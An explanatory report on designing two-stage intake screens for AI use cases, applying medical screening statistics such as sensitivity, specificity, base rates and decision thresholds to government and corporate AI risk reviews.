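# Two-stage screening of AI systems for risk before deployment

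## What a screening test is and how AI intake resembles one

Two-stage screening sorts many cases quickly so that experts need to examine only some of them closely. Doctors have used it for decades, and organisations now apply it to artificial intelligence. A team that wants to use an AI system, for example to rank job applicants, first fills in a short form. If the answers raise no concern, the team goes ahead under its organisation's ordinary rules. If the answers do raise a concern, people with more time and more information review the proposal before anyone deploys the system.

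The Australian government's National AI Centre publishes a typical form, *AI screening questions*, for organisations adopting AI. It has seven yes-or-no questions, and a team that answers "yes" to any of them should go to senior leadership or a governance committee. The Centre presents it as a quick step before a comprehensive risk assessment, not a substitute for one. The form is partly meant to keep less important proposals from overwhelming the people in charge of governance.

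The form sorts *use cases*, each of which is one AI system used for one purpose. Using a chatbot to take restaurant bookings is one use case, and using the same chatbot to give advice on medicines is another. The *intake screen* is the short questionnaire or rule at the start, and the *second-stage review* is the slower examination that confirms or clears a flag.

The designer of an intake screen must choose how readily it flags use cases for review. A screen that flags readily catches most of the risky ones, but also many harmless ones that reviewers must then clear one by one. Public health specialists have faced the question of whether this trade-off is worthwhile since at least the 1950s, and have developed terms and some calculations for it. How far their answers apply to AI is a separate question, because AI proposals differ from patients.

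### Who screens AI systems

Companies do it for their own products. Microsoft reviews what it calls Sensitive Uses before release. It supported more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, along with reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). These counts measure how much work reviewers did and don't show what share of the reviewed systems warranted review.

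Governments do it for their own agencies. Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* rules, federal agencies must check every new use case against a list of criteria. The companion guidance, the Australian Government's *Basic information*, has five of them, and any one is enough to require a full assessment:

- the AI could cause more than insignificant harm;
- it will materially influence administrative decisions;
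- the public may interact with it, or feel significant effects from it, with no human review in between;
- it uses personal, sensitive or classified information;
- the government's Digital Transformation Agency has designated the use as an elevated risk.

Agencies may adopt everything else, subject to existing obligations such as privacy law.

Canada's federal departments complete a longer questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places an automated decision system in one of four impact levels, or *tiers*, and the tier sets requirements such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement. The tool is long for a screen, but it works as one because a department's answers about its own project determine how much scrutiny follows.

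Regulators and lawmakers mostly contribute to screening by listing high-risk uses. The National AI Centre, for instance, refers readers to Article 6 and Annex III of the EU AI Act for more examples of such uses. Developers of advanced AI also screen whole models before anyone has decided how to use them. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, under which developers describe their safety practices, Microsoft reports that models it rates as high or critical risk go through further review and mitigation before deployment.

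### Screening and diagnosis

Screening is the "presumptive identification" of unrecognised disease by procedures that staff can apply quickly. This standard definition dates from a 1951 American conference on chronic disease. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), which the World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned, adopted it and made it famous. Screening sorts apparently well people into those who probably have a disease and those who probably do not. It is not a diagnosis, so a person with a suspicious result goes to a physician for one.

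Wilson and Jungner counted questionnaires among rapid screening procedures, so an AI intake form can reasonably be called a screen. They also thought that screening tests and diagnostic tests differ more in degree than in kind. A screening test has to be quick and easy, so it is allowed to be less accurate.

Counting the mistakes also requires a *target condition* and a *reference standard*. The target condition is what the screen is meant to find, defined precisely enough that two reviewers could agree on whether a use case has it. The reference standard is the best available judgment of whether a use case has the condition, and the screen is scored against it. Medical writers used to call this the gold standard. Trevethan (2017) explains in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* that the newer term became more common because some gold standards were themselves open to doubt.

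Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation screens 1,000 use cases a year and that 100 of them have the target condition. Its intake screen is broad, meaning it flags use cases readily.

| | Has the target condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 (true positives) | 270 (false positives) | 365 |
| Cleared | 5 (false negatives) | 630 (true negatives) | 635 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

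The *base rate* is the share of all screened use cases that have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of use cases with the condition that the screen flags, here 95 out of 100, or 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of use cases without the condition that the screen clears, here 630 out of 900, or 0.70. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within a single column, so they describe how the screen performs on use cases whose true status somebody already knows.

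A reviewer with a flagged proposal wants to know whether it has the condition, and so reads across a row of the table. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged use cases that have the condition, here 95 out of 365, or 26%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of cleared use cases that do not have it, here 630 out of 635, or a little over 99%.

People often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value. In the example, a flagged project has a 26% chance of being dangerous, but someone who makes this mistake would put the chance at 95% because the screen has 95% sensitivity. Trevethan compares the mistake to inferring that an animal is probably a dog because it has four legs. He tabulates several medical tests, including one for shoulder pain that has a sensitivity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 15%.

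### Why the base rate matters so much

Bayes' rule, the theorem for turning a conditional probability around, connects the two quantities:

P(condition | flag) = P(flag | condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(flag)

The bottom term, P(flag), adds up the two ways of getting a flag, rightly and wrongly. Writing *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for the base rate gives:

Positive predictive value = (Se × p) ÷ [(Se × p) + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

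For the broad screen this is (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ [(0.95 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.90)], which is 0.095 ÷ 0.365, or 26% again.

If the form stays the same but only 1% of use cases have the condition, the positive predictive value drops to about 3% (0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.297)). About one flag in 32 is then correct, compared with about one in four before. Out of 1,000 use cases, the screen still flags roughly 307, and about 297 of those flags are wrong. The reviewers' workload falls by about a sixth, while the number of real cases flagged falls by nine-tenths.

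The screen is as accurate as before. A flag multiplies the odds that a use case has the condition by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or a little over three, whatever the base rate. That raises a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 26%, but a probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to only about 3%. Medical tests behave the same way. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 82% when half the population has the condition and 19% when one person in twenty does.

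This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but notes that differences between populations can shift them. An organisation that tested its form on customer-service chatbots should not assume it will be as accurate when teams start proposing autonomous agents.

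Wilson and Jungner would probably have accepted the 270 false alarms. In looking for cases, they wrote, "a fairly high false-positive rate is acceptable", but the rate of misses should be very low, because a missed case can be a disaster for the person concerned. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In their worked example, doctors look for women with 10 grams or less of haemoglobin per 100 ml of blood. If the test flags only readings at or below 10, measurement error makes it miss a quarter of the anaemic women, though specificity is 98%. With a cut-off of 12, it misses only one in twenty, but specificity falls to 88%. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020) describes programmes that deliberately accept more false positives by setting a highly sensitive threshold, then put every positive result through a second, highly specific test.

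Others in medicine are less tolerant of false positives. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* puts the specificity that a cancer screen needs at 98% or more when the disease is rare, so that follow-up tests do not overwhelm the health system. But the specificity needed depends on the follow-up, and a skin biopsy is much less serious than abdominal surgery. M. S. Blumberg made a similar point in a 1957 list of considerations, reproduced by Schielen (2025) in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*. False positives burden diagnosticians and discredit screening, but they do less harm where diagnosis is cheap and capacity is ample. The disagreement is largely about how much harm a false alarm does, which for AI depends on what a review costs and how long it delays a project.

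### When screening is worth doing

A screening test can be very accurate and still be a waste of effort. Wilson and Jungner therefore set out ten criteria for deciding whether to screen. Similar criteria already existed; by Schielen's count, eight of the ten in an American list from 1955 resemble principles in theirs. Wilson and Jungner's criteria remain the usual starting point for decisions about medical screening, and each can be applied fairly naturally to AI.

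| Wilson and Jungner's criterion | Reading for AI intake |
|---|---|
| 1. The condition is an important health problem | The harm is serious or common enough to justify questioning every team |
| 2. An accepted treatment exists | Reviewers have remedies that work, such as redesign, safeguards, limits on use or refusal |
| 3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | The organisation has enough competent reviewers, and engineers to make the changes they ask for |
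| 4. The disease has a recognisable latent or early stage | Signs of the risk are visible in a proposal, before the system hurts anyone |
| 5. A suitable test exists | A short set of questions can separate risky use cases from harmless ones |
| 6. The population finds the test acceptable | Teams will complete the form candidly and will not work around it |
| 7. Doctors understand the condition's natural history | Someone knows how use cases of this kind go on to cause harm, and how often they never do |
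| 8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | A written rule links findings to duties, including for borderline cases |
| 9. The cost is in balance with medical spending as a whole | Forms, reviews and delays are worth their cost compared with other safety work, such as monitoring after release |
| 10. Case-finding is a continuing process | Teams repeat the screen when the system or its use changes |

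AI screens meet the tenth criterion, repeated screening, most easily. Australian agencies must check a use case again when its scope or operation changes materially, even if they earlier found it out of scope. Canadian departments complete their questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. Repetition also makes a miss less serious, since the next round may catch it.

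Wilson and Jungner thought the second criterion was perhaps the most important, because telling people about a condition that nobody can usefully treat may harm them. An intake screen has the same problem if its flags lead only to a longer form.

The seventh criterion is the hardest to meet. Wilson and Jungner wanted careful surveys of how a disease develops before screening for it began. Their cautionary example was diabetes. By a commonly accepted blood-sugar cut-off, about 13% of the population of England and Wales would have counted as diabetic, but nobody yet knew whether treating the borderline cases helped. An organisation that flags every use of personal data has much the same problem unless it knows how often such uses lead to harm. It risks the AI counterpart of *overdiagnosis*, a correct finding that brings no benefit because the harm would never have happened.

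The list also covers too little of how a screening programme is run. *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) collected 41 sets of screening principles published since 1968, including Wilson and Jungner's. Only three of the original ten principles concern the running of the programme as a whole, compared with nearly half of the 367 principles collected. The later lists cover infrastructure, coordination, ethics and performance management much more fully. Designers of AI intake who work only on the wording of the questions are repeating an omission that medicine has spent decades correcting.

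### Three differences from medicine

**The people who answer have an interest in the result.** Unlike a blood test, an intake form depends on answers from a product team, which usually wants to avoid a flag because it means delay and perhaps refusal. The Western Australian Government sends a project to its AI Advisory Board if the project's own self-assessment finds mid-range or higher risk remaining after mitigation. It also sends any project that costs more than $5 million or draws on a particular digital fund, and those triggers are much harder to avoid through favourable answers. Lack of knowledge can also lower a score, because the Government of Canada instructs departments that do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. A sensitivity of 0.95 assumes informed and candid answers, and without them the same form can be much less sensitive. The closest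 medical parallel is the pre-employment health check, in which, as WHO observes, a person can lose the job because of an unwelcome finding.

**Developers can change the system after a flag.** Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that sends emails and manages calendars for users, qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can act by itself. The team tested it and added safeguards, including a rule that the user must approve any action that sends or modifies content, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft then released it in phases. Being able to change a flagged system makes screening more practical, since the fix may take a few weeks of engineering, but it also makes false positives harder to count. If reviewers judge the altered system safe, the flag counts as a successful catch when one scores the proposal and as a false positive when one scores the finished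 product. Governments have not settled on one approach. Western Australia's risk trigger is based on the risk that remains after mitigation, while the Australian federal rules for high-risk use cases are based on the inherent rating. The same project could go to a board under the federal rules without meeting the state's risk trigger.

AI intake has no agreed reference standard. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applied three decision rules to six invented use cases: an existing scoring rule as implemented in its software, the same rule as written in its documentation, and the paper's own framework. One use case with a high risk score received a conditional "go" from the software version, a "no go" from the documented version and a "shadow" pilot from the new framework. Another received a conditional "go" from both versions of the existing rule and a "hold" from the new framework.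 The verdict can therefore depend on the choice of rule, although formulas applied to invented cases can't show how often experienced reviewers would disagree.

Wilson and Jungner pointed out a more basic problem with some quantities, such as blood pressure, that seem to vary smoothly across a population, with no separate group of diseased people at the far end. Where disease begins then depends on where someone sets the cutoff, so in theory sensitivity and specificity have no meaning. They kept the terms for practical use because most tests measure the condition indirectly and can still put a person on the wrong side of the cutoff. AI risk may well vary smoothly too. If so, an organisation has to set a cutoff for risk before it can measure how accurate its screen is. Until then, it can count its 365 flags and 635 clearances, but it can't tell how many of either are correct.

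## Deciding what the screen should find and how common it is

An organisation has to decide what a screen should detect before it can calculate the screen's sensitivity. For example, a team might propose a tool that scores CVs and ranks job applicants so that recruiters read only the top fifty. The team plans to compare the scores of men and women before launch, and to let rejected applicants ask for a human review. Whether an intake screen should flag this tool depends on the target condition, and the organisation has at least four reasonable ones to choose from.

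### Four targets for one hiring tool

The organisation could look for use cases that fall in a *legal category*. The EU AI Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk. Draft guidelines published by the European Commission in May 2026 put tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates in that group, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Even if a recruiter makes the final choice, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which a CV ranker almost certainly does. So the hiring tool falls in this category however good its safeguards are. The reference standard is the opinion of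 lawyers who know how the tool works. That opinion is provisional, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

An organisation that cares more about harm than about law could look for *inherent risk*, meaning use cases that could cause serious harm without controls. The hiring tool also has inherent risk, since a biased ranking could shut out thousands of applicants who never learn why. The reference standard is a panel of experts who imagine the tool without its safeguards, and they may well disagree about what to remove. For example, if the recruiters' reading of the top fifty counts as a safeguard, the panel has to judge a tool that hires people by itself, even though nobody has proposed using it that way.

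*Residual risk* is the harm that would remain with the planned controls in place. The hiring tool may have little of it. The ideal reference standard would work like medical follow-up, with evaluators deploying the tool, tracking the applicants and checking whether it treated anyone unfairly. That takes months and exposes real applicants to possible harm, so in practice a panel has to forecast the harm and guess whether the team will carry out its plans. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, examined AI uses that US agencies had deployed in 2025 and had themselves labelled high-impact. It reports that more than 85% of them lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risk. Missing information doesn't prove that a control is missing, but it gives a panel little reason to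 be confident that the control is in place.

Finally, the organisation could look for a *changed decision*, meaning a use case that the team would have launched as planned but that reviewers would refuse, limit or redesign. Suppose the hiring team has no plan to test how its tool scores people with gaps in their employment. If a full review would delay the launch until the team ran that test, the tool has the condition. If reviewers would approve the plan as written, it doesn't, even though the tool is legally high-risk. The reference standard is an actual full review, compared with a launch plan the team wrote beforehand.

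The table below scores the broad screen from the previous section against each target. The screen flags the same 365 use cases out of 1,000 for every target. The counts are invented.

| Target condition | Use cases that have it | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category | 150 | 135 | 90% | 37% |
| Inherent risk | 250 | 200 | 80% | 55% |
| Residual risk | 40 | 30 | 75% | 8% |
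| Changed decision | 100 | 95 | 95% | 26% |

A manager could call this screen excellent or wasteful by picking a row.

There is a good case for making a changed decision the screen's target. Full review costs money and delays projects, and its main benefit is the chance to change something. Wilson and Jungner make the same point about treatment, that finding a condition helps only if somebody can act on it. This target also leaves out dangerous projects whose teams have already dealt with the danger. And the organisation can see within weeks whether a decision changed, without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

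The main objection to this target is that it treats the reviewers' decisions as correct by definition. If a board approves everything, the base rate is zero and every flag sent to it is a false positive. A board that always asks for another paragraph in the privacy notice has a base rate near 100%, which makes the screen look extremely precise. The target also assigns no value to a review that ends in well-founded approval, though the organisation may need that approval to satisfy a regulator. Finally, teams that expect a review will fix their proposals in advance, so a programme that works lowers its own base rate and may look unnecessary.

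An organisation can fix much of this. It can decide in advance which changes are big enough to count, such as a refusal, a narrower use or a new technical safeguard. A separate panel can do the scoring, so that the regular board doesn't score its own work. Legal categories can be screened under a separate rule, since legal duties apply whether or not a review would change anything. With those fixes, a changed decision looks like the best target for an intake screen, because it bears directly on whether a second-stage review is worth having. It is a worse target for judging the whole programme, because reviewers can change many decisions without preventing any harm, and only measuring residual risk would show that.

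### How common high-risk AI is

The main published base rates are for legal or policy categories. In 2021 the European Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It made this assumption to estimate what its proposed AI Act would cost, before legislators had settled which uses the Act would cover.

Three German studies have since made such counts. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, an initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 systems from a public library of business uses. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) classified 514 AI projects that their developers had described in a national database. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026) covered 628 startups. In this last study, language models proposed the labels and experts checked them, overruling about one in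 ten.

In the United States, federal agencies publish inventories of their AI use cases, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines them. Agencies mark the uses that need extra safeguards. In 2024 they labeled these uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". For 2025 the label was "high-impact", OMB's term for AI that could have significant effects once deployed.

| Source | What it counts | Share with the label |
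|---|---|---|
| European Commission's assumption, 2021 | AI applications | 5–15% |
| appliedAI | 106 business systems | 18%, or 58% with all unclear cases |
| Hauer and colleagues | 514 German projects | 31% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 559 German startups | 25.4% |
| US inventory for 2024 | 2,133 federal use cases | 16.5% |
| US inventory for 2025 | 3,611 federal use cases | 12.3% |

Martorana (2025), the US government's chief information officer at the time, gave a lower American figure for 2024 in *AI in Action*, approximately 13%. That matches OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) as of 17 December, when it had 1,757 use cases from 37 agencies, 227 of them with the label. By 23 January, four more agencies had been added, and the updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had 2,133 use cases, 351 of them with the label. The Justice Department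 added 240 use cases and all 124 of the new labels. The departments of Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration added the other 136 use cases.

The older total is still in use. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* measures growth from 1,757 and gets 105%, while Brookings starts from the later total and gets 69%. For 2025, Government Executive and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, both report 3,611 uses, with 445 labeled high-impact and 215 of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

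All of these rates measure how often use cases are labelled high-risk, not how often they cause harm. A use case gets the label based on its purpose, and the researchers didn't follow the systems to see whether anyone was harmed. A hiring tool labelled high-risk may never harm an applicant, while a chatbot without the label may give someone dangerous advice. The figures are a rough starting point for an organisation that screens for legal categories, but they could be far too high or far too low for the other three targets.

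### Why the figures differ

The appliedAI Institute's findings don't show that the Commission's assumption was too low, although the Institute concludes that the share of high-risk startups "significantly exceeds" it. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the Institute counted companies and gave each one the label of its riskiest use case. The 628 startups had 2,451 use cases, or about four each. If every startup had exactly four, and each use case independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one high-risk use case would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or 25%. That is almost exactly what the Institute found, and 7% is well inside the Commission's range. The rate per use case is probably higher than 7%, because real use cases aren't independent. A company with one medical product, for example, is likely to have another.

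The mix of use cases matters at least as much. In appliedAI's sample, nine of the ten human-resources systems were clearly high-risk, and none of the 14 in marketing and sales were. Human resources supplied fewer than a tenth of the systems but almost half of the high-risk ones. Medical devices similarly raise the figure from Hauer and colleagues, accounting for 98 of their 160 high-risk projects. Without the devices, the high-risk share falls from 31% to 15% (62 of 416). Excluding Veterans Affairs lowers the American rate for 2025 from 12.3% to 7.1%.

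The apparent share of high-impact uses also depends on what agencies list in their inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify many uses of ordinary commercial software without listing each one, but they still had to list every high-impact use, which raises the share. NASA's inventory lowered the share by growing from 18 entries to 425, only one of which is high-impact. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started including research uses, with no major change in its actual use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). If NASA's total had stayed at 18, the government-wide share would have been 13.9%.

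The definitions changed too. appliedAI and Hauer and colleagues worked from drafts of the AI Act. The Institute used the final Act but ignored the exemptions for preparatory work and similar tasks, because the Commission had not yet explained them, and this can only have raised its count. In the United States, Brookings describes a change from AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is "the principal basis" for one. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out* describes the two definitions as fairly similar and says both depend on "a principal basis", so it isn't clear how much the test changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years and found that 175 kept the label, 32 lost it and eight gained it, a net fall of about 12%. For more than half of the removals, agencies wrote that the AI was not the principal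 basis for a decision.

The phrase "principal basis" is an example of a badly specified target condition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

Estimates of how common high-risk systems are also depend on how unclear cases are counted. appliedAI found 19 of its 106 systems clearly high-risk and 42 unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Officials in the EU institutions suggested that most of the 42 could be low-risk, but appliedAI expected companies in doubt to treat their systems as high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe left 69 unclear startups out of its 25.4% estimate, and including them gives a range of 23% to 34%. Often a system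 is unclear only because a small detail is missing. For example, shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of employees.

Experts may need discussion to agree even on the cases they eventually settle. Hauer and colleagues had two computer scientists and a legal scholar classify every project independently. All three agreed at once on 60.5% of 514 projects, compared with 26% expected by chance, and this figure excludes 21 projects on which they never agreed. The team considers its agreement very high given that the project descriptions weren't written with the AI Act in mind. That is fair, but this level of agreement makes for a weak reference standard until the reviewers have discussed their differences.

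The share of AI uses labelled high-impact also depends on each agency's practice. Under the same OMB memo in the same year, it was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice, 23% at Homeland Security and under 1% at Health and Human Services (HHS), which labelled two of its 447 uses. Different missions explain some of this variation but probably not all of it, since Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses at HHS, compared with 166 at Veterans Affairs.

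One HHS system extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families. It was labeled "safety-impacting" in 2024 but lost the label in 2025, on the grounds that it only extracts data and its outputs aren't a principal basis for decisions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the margin for error in such a use is "extremely low". FedScoop could not establish whether HHS had misclassified anything. Agencies across the government declined to label 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under OMB's rules. Counting those would raise the 2025 high-impact rate from 12.3% to 15.4%.

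### Estimating an organisation's own base rate

Because base rates vary this much, an organisation would do better to measure its own than to borrow one. To do so, it lists every use case teams proposed in the past year, including those the intake screen cleared, and draws a random sample. Reviewers then give each sampled use case a full review against the chosen target condition, without knowing which ones the screen flagged.

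Say the organisation had 1,000 proposals and samples 200, and reviewers find the condition in 20. The estimated base rate is 10%. To show how far off this could be through the luck of the draw, the organisation can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. The simplest formula for it works badly with small counts. A better one is the score interval, devised by the statistician Edwin Wilson (a different Wilson from the one in Wilson and Jungner):

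[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share found in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, which is not much narrower than the Commission's guess. Given the broad screen's sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value could be from 18% to 36%. A sample of 50 with five positives gives a much wider interval, from 4.3% to 21.4%.

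If the sample contains no positives, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. After sixty reviews with no positives, the base rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%, or 50 use cases in 1,000.

Fully reviewing a sample of 200 proposals adds about 127 reviews, because the broad screen flags 36.5% of proposals and would have sent about 73 of the 200 to full review anyway. The sample covers a fifth of the year's proposals, so the interval is about a tenth narrower if the organisation only wants to know about that year. It should keep the wider interval for planning next year's reviews.

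The formula assumes that the reviewers are right. If they can't decide on eight of the 200, the organisation should work out the interval twice, first counting the eight as negative and then as positive. The combined range is 6.6% to 19.5%. Having two people review each use case separately would show how often they disagree before they confer.

The list may also be wrong. When Congress's audit office, the GAO, checked agency inventories for fiscal 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 out of 20. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI. Omissions are harder to repair, because a random sample from the list can't include a tool that a team never registered.

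## Setting how readily the screen should flag

After choosing a target condition and estimating its base rate, an organisation must decide how readily its intake screen should flag systems. The harm done by a false alarm depends on what a review costs and how often reviewers make mistakes, both of which a designer can roughly estimate. The usual argument for flagging readily assumes that this harm is small because reviewers will clear false alarms at the second stage.

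### What the two stages achieve together

Call a use case risky if it has the target condition and harmless if it does not. Reviewers can catch a risky use case only if the intake screen flags it first, so both stages have to get it right. If *Se1* is the sensitivity of the intake screen and *Se2* is the sensitivity of the second-stage review, then:

Net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2

A harmless use case ends up under unnecessary controls only if both stages get it wrong. The screen wrongly flags it with probability 1 − Sp1, and reviewers then wrongly confirm the flag with probability 1 − Sp2. That gives:

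Net specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2)

Adding a second stage can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, which is why medical programmes put the more sensitive test first. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on neglected tropical diseases, points out that the second test can also be more expensive or laborious, since only people who test positive on the first need it.

Suppose the reviewers in the running example have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The table compares the broad screen with a narrow one with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Both screens sort the same 1,000 use cases, 100 of them risky. Fractions in the table are averages.

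| | Broad screen | Narrow screen |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases sent to review | 365 | 170 |
| Risky use cases found | 85.5 | 72 |
| Risky use cases missed at intake | 5 | 20 |
| Risky use cases missed at review | 9.5 | 8 |
| Harmless use cases wrongly confirmed | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Net sensitivity | 85.5% | 72% |
| Net specificity | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The broad screen requires 195 more reviews and finds 13.5 more risky use cases, or about 14 extra reviews for each additional risky use case. Its false alarms lower positive predictive value, but the reviewers make up most of the loss. Only 26% of the use cases it flags are risky, compared with 86% of those the reviewers confirm.

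With the broad screen, reviewers miss more risky use cases than the form does. Loosening the form further would hardly help. If the organisation sent all 1,000 use cases to review, it would find 4.5 additional risky ones but would need 635 more reviews. Raising the reviewers' sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.95 would find slightly more than 4.5 with no extra reviews.

### When both stages make the same mistake

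Multiplying the two stages' figures assumes that the stages err independently. Ausvet's online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, explains that this means that, among cases with the same true status, one test is equally accurate whatever the other test found. AI intake can easily break this condition, because reviewers often start from the form that produced the flag. For example, a team might tick "uses health data" for a tool that only stores the dates of first-aid courses. The wrong answer triggers the flag, and a reviewer who reads only the form will probably confirm it.

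*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas that allow for this:

Net sensitivity = Se1 × Se2 + CovSe

Net specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2) + CovSp]

The covariance terms, CovSe and CovSp, measure how much more often the stages agree than they would by chance, among risky and harmless use cases respectively. If reviewers with a specificity of 0.95 looked at all 900 harmless use cases, they would wrongly confirm 45. When the stages err independently, the broad screen flags only 30% of those 45, which gives the 13.5 in the table. But if whatever misleads the reviewers also always triggers the screen, all 45 reach the reviewers, and wrong confirmations more than triple.

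Shared errors appear to help slightly with finding risky use cases. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive among people who were positive on the first. In the example, the organisation could find up to 90 risky use cases instead of 85.5, because the reviewers would also have missed the ones that the form misses. This assumes that the reviewers keep an overall sensitivity of 0.90, which is doubtful if they see only the form, since a team that leaves profiling off the form also hides it from the reviewers.

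HIV testing has the same problem. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* describes how a standard WHO procedure that combines two rapid tests fails when both give a false positive. The main cause is cross-reactivity, in which antibodies made against something else bind to the test. Adding a third rapid test as a tie-breaker makes misdiagnosis more likely in these cases, since the same antibodies affect it unpredictably. WHO's 2015 guidelines therefore tell programmes to pick tests that are unlikely to share false reactions, according to *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*. They also require three positive results where fewer than 5% of people have HIV, and two elsewhere. A third colleague reading the same AI intake form is like the tie-breaker, so reviewers need a different kind of evidence, such as tests of the system or a conversation with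 its engineers.

An organisation can avoid the independence assumption by measuring reviewers' accuracy on use cases that its own screen has flagged. Those figures apply to that screen, though, and may not hold if its threshold changes. A broader screen sends reviewers subtler cases. If reviewers catch only 60% of the 15 extra risky use cases it flags, the organisation finds nine more and needs about 22 reviews to find each one.

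### The probability that justifies a review

Whether 14 or 22 reviews are too many depends on what is at stake. For a single use case, let *p* be the chance that it has the target condition, given the team's answers. A review helps only if the use case has the condition and the reviewers detect it. If *s* is the second-stage sensitivity (Se2) and *L* is the loss that a correct catch avoids, the expected benefit of a review is p × s × L.

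Against this, the organisation pays *r*, the cost of the review, every time. It may also impose controls on a harmless project. That happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − Sp2), and *K* is the cost of the wrongly imposed controls. The screen should therefore flag the use case when:

p·s·L > r + (1 − p)(1 − Sp2)·K

Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which a review is worthwhile:

Threshold = [r + (1 − Sp2)·K] ÷ [s·L + (1 − Sp2)·K]

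Suppose L is $500,000, r is $5,000 and s is 0.9. Without K, the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 450,000, or 1.1%. If K is $250,000 and Sp2 is 0.95, the threshold is 17,500 ÷ 462,500, or 3.8%. Even at this higher threshold, the screen should flag use cases that are about 25 times as likely to be harmless as risky.

With the same numbers, a false alarm costs more than the review it triggers, because reviewers wrongly confirm one harmless flag in 20. At $250,000 per wrong confirmation, this adds an average of $12,500 per harmless flag, two and a half times the price of the review itself. Better reviewing therefore makes it cheaper to flag readily. If the reviewers' specificity rose to 0.99, the threshold would fall to 1.7%.

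This reasoning comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two probability thresholds for deciding when to order a test. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. The threshold for AI review is their testing threshold, and *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* states it in the same algebraic form, with the cost and harm of the test in place of r.

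The upper threshold, 81% with the illustrative numbers, is also useful in AI intake. Above it, the organisation does better to impose controls immediately than to pay for a review that will almost certainly call for them. This works only for standard controls, because reviewers often have to work out which safeguards a particular system needs.

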